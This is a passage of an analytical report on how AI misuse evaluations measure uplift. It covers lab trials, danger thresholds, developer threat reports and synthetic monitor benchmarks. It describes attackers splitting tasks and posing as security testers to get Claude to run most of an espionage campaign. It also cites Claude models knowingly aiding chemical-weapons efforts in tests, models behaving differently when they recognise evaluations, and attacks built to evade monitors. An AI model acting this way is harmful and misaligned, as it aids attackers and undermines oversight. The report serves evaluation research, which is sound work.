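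The evidence comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests. The ten participants without technical backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, which make up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person was compared with themselves. This removes the effect of differences in ability, but the gain could still be unusually large if these ten people happened to be good at using models.

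The study's finding about safeguards is also weaker than it sounds. According to its abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards, but that figure covers everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, including people who didn't mention safeguards. The problems came from benchmarks and, like WMDP's questions, may rarely trigger a refusal.

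### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave their participants goals, such as keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, but no instructions or training on the equipment. Three of the five tasks formed a core series that resembled the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four participants with models and five without completed the series, a difference too small to be evidence that either group did better.

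The researchers had planned for much higher rates, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power). Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Raising this statistical power to 90% would have required more than 400 people per group.

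After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a drop in success of about a quarter, and they put the probability of any gain at about 86%. The figure can't simply be compounded over several tasks, because three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to almost 2.9, while the same analysis estimated only 1.32 for the core sequence.

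People with access to language models seemed to get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who fails an early stage also misses the later ones. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons, any of which could have looked significant by chance.

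### Ten people and a nonexistent red button

The Los Alamos trial had a clearer difference between groups but far fewer participants. There were three successes with o1 and one without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report totals of four successes with o1 and three without after second attempts, but they mention only one additional success in the control group, which would make two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't represent an attacker working alone.

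They conclude that such studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance. While preparing the trial, for example, they tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, and it kept telling volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. Ten people are enough to reveal a problem like this. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often novices succeed, and observation alone can't reliably measure that.

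They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise there is little room for uplift. The core sequence in the larger trial met this condition, but hardly anyone with models could finish it either. Ideally, organisers would find a task that is slightly too hard without the model but barely manageable with it, which may take a lot of piloting. A partial solution is to divide the work into segments and let people start each one even if they failed the one before, so that all participants provide evidence about the later steps.

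### Why written and physical results differ

The February trials used mostly the same models, so the models can't explain the difference in results. Some of the difference may be chance, because the two intervals overlap slightly when both results are expressed as ratios of success rates. The computer-based study's interval starts at about 2.4, and the laboratory trial's ends at 2.62.

Manual skill, the obvious explanation for the rest, can't by itself account for a smaller ratio. Suppose 10% of pupils in the balloon class write a correct plan without a model and 40% with one, but only one in five of those pupils can fill and seal a balloon. Then 2% launch successfully without the model and 8% with it. Uplift falls from 30 percentage points to six, but the model still quadruples the success rate. The ratio shrinks only if the model helps less with whatever stops people in practice, or if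 people without it can learn the same things elsewhere.

In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle the equipment. People with models requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Greater use of the models did not predict success in the cell-growing task, and 40% of the people who had models never uploaded a picture to them.

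Laboratory work also includes problems that people solve at a desk, such as choosing which pieces of DNA to use, and some of the models' worst mistakes in the laboratory trial concerned that choice. Yet in the computer-based study, a programming task on DNA design showed the largest benefit from using models, with average scores of 78% with them and 17% without. The participants in that task could program and had only one assignment, while the laboratory novices had several. A model's usefulness for the same kind of problem may depend heavily on who is using it and what else they have to do.

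A simulation that scores only text measures whether the attacker ends up with a good plan. To find out how many good plans would work, evaluators need physical trials on harmless stand-in tasks. But text scores don't always overstate the danger, because messages are a large part of a fraud, and running a working program takes no manual skill.

Physical trials can also underestimate danger. METR (2026), a research organisation that took part in the large laboratory trial, points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model, and that other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new models came out while it ran. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. This schedule works only if a developer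 can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

### Beam against another model

Reflection, an AI developer, faced this problem with Beam, a model it planned to release for download. In its trial, ten people used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which was already available to download. That comparison can show whether Beam would add to an existing danger, which is sensible to check before such a release. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", and testing that claim directly would require a group without a model.

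The low scores give the claim some support. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. A control group without a model couldn't have scored below zero, so the average gain in this sample was at most 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3.

The sample is too small to extend that conclusion to other novices. If one novice in ten could write a workable plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time. Reflection would have needed 59 participants, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in twenty. Even a rate of one in twenty could be serious for a model that anyone can download.

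One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's average drops from 6.6 to 1.1. Reflection sees the difference between the groups as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but the result could have reversed if this person had been in the other group. The high score is also a reason to doubt the conclusion about Kimi K3, because among thousands of would-be attackers, most may fail completely and the danger comes from the few who do well.

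Several features of the design made low scores likely. Participants had no scientific training, and they had only five hours and their assigned model to work with. The threshold framework excludes people with no relevant training from most of its tests because such people can't turn a model's instructions into action. Refusals may also explain some of the zeros. In another test in the report, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Someone who downloaded Beam could retrain it to stop refusing.

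Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, because Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts. Reflection used both the trial and such tests to rate Beam's biological risk as "Limited", and it acknowledges that the trial's results are not statistically significant. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that Reflection found no sign of Beam helping complete beginners more than Kimi K3 does.

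Neither of the two laboratory trials used a model from 2026. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but has not yet reported results.

### From a trial result to a danger threshold

The *Threshold Exceedance Framework*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets out a rule that developers can use to turn a trial's result, a difference with a margin of error, into a decision. Uplift is "material" if the improvement on at least one measure is statistically significant, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve a plan they already have.

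To test the second case, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the four extra hours of work. Requiring uplift in both cases reduces the risk of a false alarm, but a model that helped a lot in only one case would pass.

The trial shows that a model can give good instructions without providing material uplift. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans that people wrote with the model expert-level for instruction, well above the framework's 10% threshold for that measure. But the model did not meet the test for material uplift in chemistry, because the plans were not sufficiently better than those of people with only the internet.

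The 10% rule is also insensitive to large relative increases in small probabilities. If a model raised the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 8%, the eightfold rise would not count as material.

A separate criterion compares the estimated success of model-assisted plans with the historical record. Attackers used a weapon in 3 of 42 recorded radiological plots and 214 of 387 chemical ones, so the thresholds are 7% and 55%. Experts put the chance of delivering the weapon at 23% for the radiological plans and 11% for the chemical ones, so only the radiological plans exceeded their threshold. If the thresholds were swapped, only the chemical plans would exceed theirs. The threshold is therefore lower in a domain where most past plots failed, even though the same success rate would be no more dangerous there. The criterion also doesn't account for how well people did without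 the model.

The experts' estimates are uncertain because nobody could test the plans by carrying them out. For the biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on attackers' operations put it at 19.6%. If experts are equally pessimistic about plans from both groups of participants, the error largely cancels out when evaluators calculate uplift, but not when they compare an estimate with a fixed threshold.

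The main rule also lets a model pass when the evidence is uncertain. A small trial rarely produces a significant difference, so it is more likely than a large one to clear a dangerous model. A more cautious rule would clear a model only if the whole margin of error were below the threshold.

By that standard, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is more informative than its low power suggests. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core sequence extends only about seven percentage points in the models' favour. The trial can therefore rule out a ten-point gain for those participants and models, though not a doubling of a small success rate. The Beam trial can't rule out a ten-point gain, because a group of ten people could easily have no successes even if the true rate were above 10%.

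Ten points is a somewhat arbitrary limit, because the harm depends on what people do with their new skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A developer could decide how much extra risk it is willing to accept, then use estimates like this to work out how much uplift should prevent a release. The forecasts are only expert judgement, but they connect the threshold to the harm it is meant to prevent.

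## How closely simulations match real misuse

The forecasters who linked laboratory skill to outbreaks had to assume that the people in a trial resemble the people who might cause one. Faithfulness is the degree to which a simulated attacker's behaviour and success match those of the real attackers it represents. Evaluators can divide it into three questions:

1. Does the simulated attacker behave like real ones, asking for the same kinds of help in the same way?
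2. Does it have the same information, tools, helpers and time?
3. Does its success rate predict theirs?

A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Simulated balloon pupils might ask exactly what real pupils ask, but work from a meteorologist's list of steps that no real class has. Their success rate might still match that of real classes if the advantage from the list happens to be offset by a limit of twelve questions.

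Evaluators need records of real attackers to judge how closely a simulation matches real misuse. The main sources are police statements and developers' threat reports, which describe misuse that a company has found and stopped.

### Plain questions before the Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier killed himself in a rented Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he asked ChatGPT at least 17 questions within one hour in the days before the explosion. His questions were about where to get materials and weapons, what the law allowed, and whether part of his plan would work.

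Brown and colleagues describe the case as decomposition because he asked about parts of the plan instead of asking how to build a bomb. His questions fit that description, but the public accounts don't show that he split the task to avoid a refusal. The questions police released were in simple, undisguised English, and he may have typed them as he would into a search engine. Simulated attackers that carefully make each subtask look harmless are more cautious than he seems to have been, so a filter that misses their requests might have caught his.

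It is unclear how much the model contributed. A police official credited ChatGPT with a technical detail that made the plan work. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, that the answers contained only publicly available information and came with warnings. Both statements could be true, because public information can still help someone who would not otherwise have found it. Uplift depends on what the soldier would have done with only a search engine, which nobody can test. Investigators also didn't yet know what had set off the explosion, and some of the material had not detonated as he probably intended.

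### Job fraud shared between operators and contractors

The people who sought remote jobs under false identities used ChatGPT for much longer and for many more things. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes requests at every stage of recruitment. The users had ChatGPT tailor CVs to particular job advertisements, invent referees, and write posts to recruit people who would keep company laptops at home. After they were apparently hired, they used it to write code and messages to colleagues, and asked it for excuses to avoid video calls.

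OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* report (June 2025) distinguishes core operators from people who were probably contractors. The operators tried to automate CV writing and researched ways to run laptops remotely. The likely contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write to the operators about their pay. The work was therefore split between people as well as between requests, and no single account contained all of it.

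Most simulations stop when the attacker has a good answer. In this fraud, getting the job was an intermediate step, and much of the model's later help was with ordinary office tasks that an honest employee might also ask about. The model's main contribution was probably speed, since a person can write a CV without help but not hundreds of them in a week. A test that scores one CV as convincing or unconvincing would not measure that gain. OpenAI could not assess whether the schemes succeeded, and it said in February that it could see only a small portion of the activity.

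### An espionage campaign run largely by a program

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets were about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built a program around the programming agent Claude Code. The program broke each intrusion into technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, sent them to separate copies of Claude, tracked the results and used them to choose the next jobs.

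Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

The simulated attackers in the decomposition studies hardly adapt their requests. BSD also allows at most twelve calls per task, whereas the attackers in the espionage campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Irregular's scenarios and AISI's simulated company network are closer to real misuse because the model has to adapt over a long attack.

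The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, which is different from uplift. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of these networks without Claude, perhaps with more staff or against fewer targets. Claude also slowed the group down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A test with a reliable grader leaves out this extra work, because the grader does the checking for the attacker.

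### What the threat reports leave out

Reports from 2026 describe a wide range of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. WDBO (2026) lists spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored propaganda groups among the users, and reports that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also describes work on software for conventional weapons, and cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

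Anthropic (2026) also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The patterns in these accounts cast doubt on using an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques to judge how dangerous they are. If that holds more widely, an evaluator who ranks attacker profiles by skill may spend the most effort on the wrong ones.

Attackers also rarely depend on one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that they mostly added AI to their existing ways of working and increasingly used several models. An influence operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. This supports testing models in combination, as Jones and colleagues did. However, the operation seems to have used another model because it needed one that could make videos, whereas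 the attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments turn to a second model because the first one refuses.

These reports can mislead evaluators because they cover only the misuse that developers detect. OpenAI noted that using AI at every step had made the job applicants more exposed to detection, and sustained activity eventually revealed the espionage campaign. Suppose 100 people each send a model 1,000 requests for a harmful project, and 900 people each send 15. If the developer catches half of the heavy users and 2% of the light ones, it will have records of 50 heavy users and 18 light ones. Heavy users would then make up almost three-quarters of the known cases, though they are only a tenth of the attackers. The Las Vegas soldier was a light user, and the public learned of his questions from the police after the explosion.

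An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't appear in any developer's records. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, acknowledges a similar limit when it describes the company as only one part of the world of AI.

Even for known cases, developers publish summaries instead of full conversations. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign omits how many requests Claude refused and how often the operators rephrased them. Evaluators can learn from such a summary what kinds of help attackers want, but not how persistent a simulated attacker should be.

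The evidence is weakest on whether simulated success rates predict real ones. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" among roughly 30 targets, and AISI's model completed the attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks, defenders and models were all different, and AISI's model started with access to the network, so a match between the two rates would be a coincidence.

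Evaluators could use harmless tasks to test more directly how well simulations predict real behavior. For example, they could simulate a hundred classes using a model to help them send up a camera on a balloon, then give the same model to a hundred real classes and compare how many recover their cameras. They should also compare what the classes ask and how they fail, because errors that cancel out can still produce the right total. Such a study could show whether simulated novices are generally too capable or give up too quickly, but it could not reproduce an attacker's motive or fear of arrest.

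### Transcripts in which a model plays almost every part

Real conversations are scarce, so some researchers have a model write artificial ones. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) produced about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors, which are separate systems that read a conversation and flag harm. In one large group of these transcripts, a user splits a task into steps.

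The user's messages in that group came from an existing dataset of 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, with three to thirteen requests in each harmful task. Gemma 4, a downloadable model, wrote everything else. After each request, it wrote the assistant's next step and the result of any tool the assistant used, although no tool ran. For the harmful tasks, the researchers told Gemma 4 the attacker's real goal and asked it to portray a model that fails to recognise the attack and goes along with it.

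There were practical reasons for this design. Without the goal, Gemma 4 might misread an ambiguous request and call the wrong tool. Real agents often refuse, which would leave few completed attacks for a monitor to read. The method also takes little compute, an estimated 8 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the whole benchmark.

The design assumes compliance, so the transcripts can't show how often an attacker would get help. They can't show how often an attack works either, because Gemma 4 also writes the world's response. In one example, simulated employees hand over their passwords and the stolen logins are accepted. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user never reacts to a bad answer, whereas the espionage operators had to deal with false claims throughout.

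Telling Gemma 4 the goal also sometimes led the assistant to act on it before the user had asked for the decisive step. A second model, Claude Opus 5, looked for the first harmful action in each transcript. It found one in 512 of the ordinary harmful transcripts, and in 312 of those the action came before the point marked in the original dataset. Pramod and colleagues attribute this to the leaked goal, although they also found that the dataset's mark was late in roughly 17% of transcripts. Across both versions of the harmful tasks, Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of 1,164 transcripts. Counting all 1,164 as successful attacks would therefore include some in which nothing harmful happened.

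The researchers used a program to check their transcripts for missing messages and empty tool results, and used Gemma 4 to judge whether each step was coherent and answered the request. All 1,165 ordinary transcripts passed the coherence check. But Gemma 4 was judging its own output, and a conversation can be coherent without resembling anything a real attacker would write.

In a more thorough check, they regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without telling Gemma 4 the goal. A monitor flagged 42 of the original transcripts and 40 of the regenerated ones, which suggests that telling Gemma 4 the goal made little difference. In 34 of those 40, however, the first flag fell on a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. The check is therefore weak evidence about monitors that judge the assistant's actions, the kind Pramod and colleagues recommend, because those monitors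 depend most on the text Gemma 4 wrote.

The transcripts are still useful for comparing monitors on the same material and for finding obvious weaknesses. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety because a real attacker can be more inventive. They also warn that performance on invented tool results may not carry over to real ones.

### How instructions shape the simulated attacker

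Unlike a real attacker, who starts with their own goal, a tester starts with instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some named one kind of harm, while others asked testers to make the model misbehave in any way they could.

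The researchers then took five instruction sheets from real exercises with human testers. They had a model rewrite each sheet for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model followed every version and sent each of five target models 100 requests per version. After the researchers removed failed responses, 20,812 answers remained, and another model graded each one as harmful or not.

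| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks or topics | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, one specific harm 17.3% |

Instruction sheets with examples had a success rate 1.5 times that of sheets without them. But this comparison splits only five sheets into two groups, and any other difference between the groups could explain the gap. The result for definitions has the same problem. The evidence on detail about the harm is stronger, because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied that detail within every sheet, but the differences are smaller.

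The average also hides a large effect on GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models. When the instructions named physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with about 5% when the instructions were more specific. The broad instructions may have let the attacker choose milder requests, which the model is more likely to answer. If so, the higher success rate doesn't mean the attacker obtained anything more dangerous.

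The experiment involved no people, so its results show how instructions affect a simulated attacker and only suggest how they affect human testers. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the wording is too sensitive to publish. Evaluators who want a realistic attacker should also be able to cite the attacker profile or case record that each part of the instructions is based on. An expert's example attack or list of steps gives a simulated novice expert knowledge.

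The setting of a simulated attack can matter as much as its wording. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in certain tests where they operated a computer. In some of these tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts such as chemical weapons development. Tests run only in a chat window would not have found this.

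### Models that recognise a test

The target model may also recognise that the attacker is simulated and behave differently than it would with a real one. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the tests involved an agent using tools. The models studied are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting tests.

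Artificial material contains many clues that a scenario is simulated. One of the 25 tools in Pramod and colleagues' transcripts is called "create_virus", which no ordinary assistant product would offer. This didn't affect their benchmark, because Gemma 4 was playing a role, but for a model being tested, such a tool would be good evidence of a simulation.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) provides evidence that it can. The models in the study took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test. Those actions were the models' own misconduct, though, and a model may respond differently when a user asks for harmful help.

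A model that recognizes a misuse test might refuse more often in order to appear safe, which would make it look safer than it is. It might instead help more often because nothing real seems to be at stake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The espionage group exploited the second possibility by presenting a real attack as a test. Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by adjusting every score in the same direction.

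Evaluators can measure how much an artificial setup affects refusals by running the same task in two versions, one with obviously artificial names and tools and the other with material copied from ordinary use. If the model refuses 60% of requests in the artificial version and 35% in the natural one, the artificial version makes the model look safer than it would be in use. Evaluators should also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

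### Which way common simplifications push

The table lists common simplifications and their usual effect on the measured risk. Whether a simplification raises or lowers the measured risk depends on the attacker, so an evaluator has to check each row against the attacker's profile.

| Simplification | Usual effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes the steps | Overstates | A lone novice has no such plan |
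| The baseline has only a search engine | Overstates uplift | Many attackers could also download an unrestricted model |
| An answer key picks out the successful try | Overstates | The attacker may not recognise a right answer |
| No defenders or police | Overstates | Failed attempts have no consequences |
| A model invents the tool results | Overstates success | The invented world tends to cooperate |
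| Only the written plan counts | Usually overstates | Good plans can fail in the laboratory |
| Testers switch the safeguards off | Overstates what ordinary users get | Real users would meet some refusals |
| All requests are fixed in advance | Understates | The attacker can't rephrase or follow up |
| The attacker states a criminal purpose | Understates | Real attackers often claim a legitimate one |
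| Few attempts or little time | Understates | Real projects can last for months |
| Chat only, with no agent or other tools | Understates | Attackers can delegate long tasks |
| The model recognises the test | Either | It may refuse more or help more |

The UK fraud study combines several of these simplifications. Its expert-written scripts tend to raise the measured success rate, while its fixed requests and simple elicitation tend to lower it. Counting the rows on each side would not show whether such a test overstates or understates real misuse overall, because one simplification can outweigh all the others. For example, supplying a third step that a novice could never have thought of might raise success from zero to 40%, while a longer time limit might add only two points. Evaluators can estimate the effect of a simplification by removing only that one and running the test again.

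### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Evaluators can deliberately simulate a worst-case attacker, who gets every advantage that someone might plausibly have, such as an expert's plan, the best tools and many attempts. A realistic attacker gets only the advantages that evidence about a particular kind of attacker supports.

The main argument for simulating a worst-case attacker is that if a well-equipped team can't get dangerous help from a model, weaker attackers probably can't either. Threat reports are a poor guide to the most capable attackers, who may be the best at avoiding detection, and real attackers will have better tools next year. Constraints on the simulated attacker can also produce false reassurance. When Pramod and colleagues let an attacking model reword transcripts but not change the harmful actions in them, it got past the monitors in at most 5 of 40 cases per test. They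 contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, whose attacks were designed from the start to avoid detection. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of those 40 attacks in all ten trials. The monitors and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the attacker's contribution exactly, but the constrained attacker's low success rate is clearly weak evidence of how a more capable one would do.

One argument for simulating attackers realistically is that generous assumptions multiply. Suppose a realistic attacker succeeds 5% of the time, and an expert plan, unlimited attempts and perfect checking of answers would each double that rate. A test that assumes all three would show a 40% success rate for an attacker who may not exist. A developer who acts on that result could block many honest chemists and security researchers to stop very few criminals. A test focused on elaborate disguises may also overlook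 plain requests like those of the Las Vegas soldier.

Evaluators can also choose the wrong worst case. For a decision about uplift, the worst case is the attacker who gains the most from the model. The most skilled attacker may show the least uplift, as the specialist did in the six-step task.

Simulated worst-case attackers are well suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, especially publishing a model for download. They are also well suited to finding flaws in a safeguard before launch, because engineers can fix a flaw whether or not a typical criminal would have found it. Realistic attackers are better for estimating how often harm will occur, deciding how many suspicious accounts staff need to review, and weighing a restriction against the burden it puts on honest users.

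To help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, evaluators can start by simulating a worst-case attacker. If even that attacker gains almost nothing, they have little reason to run a more detailed simulation. If the attacker gains a lot, they can remove the attacker's advantages one at a time. Suppose success falls from 40% to 6% when they remove an expert's plan. The developer should then find out whether a novice could get a similar plan from the model itself, because if so, the 40% may be realistic.
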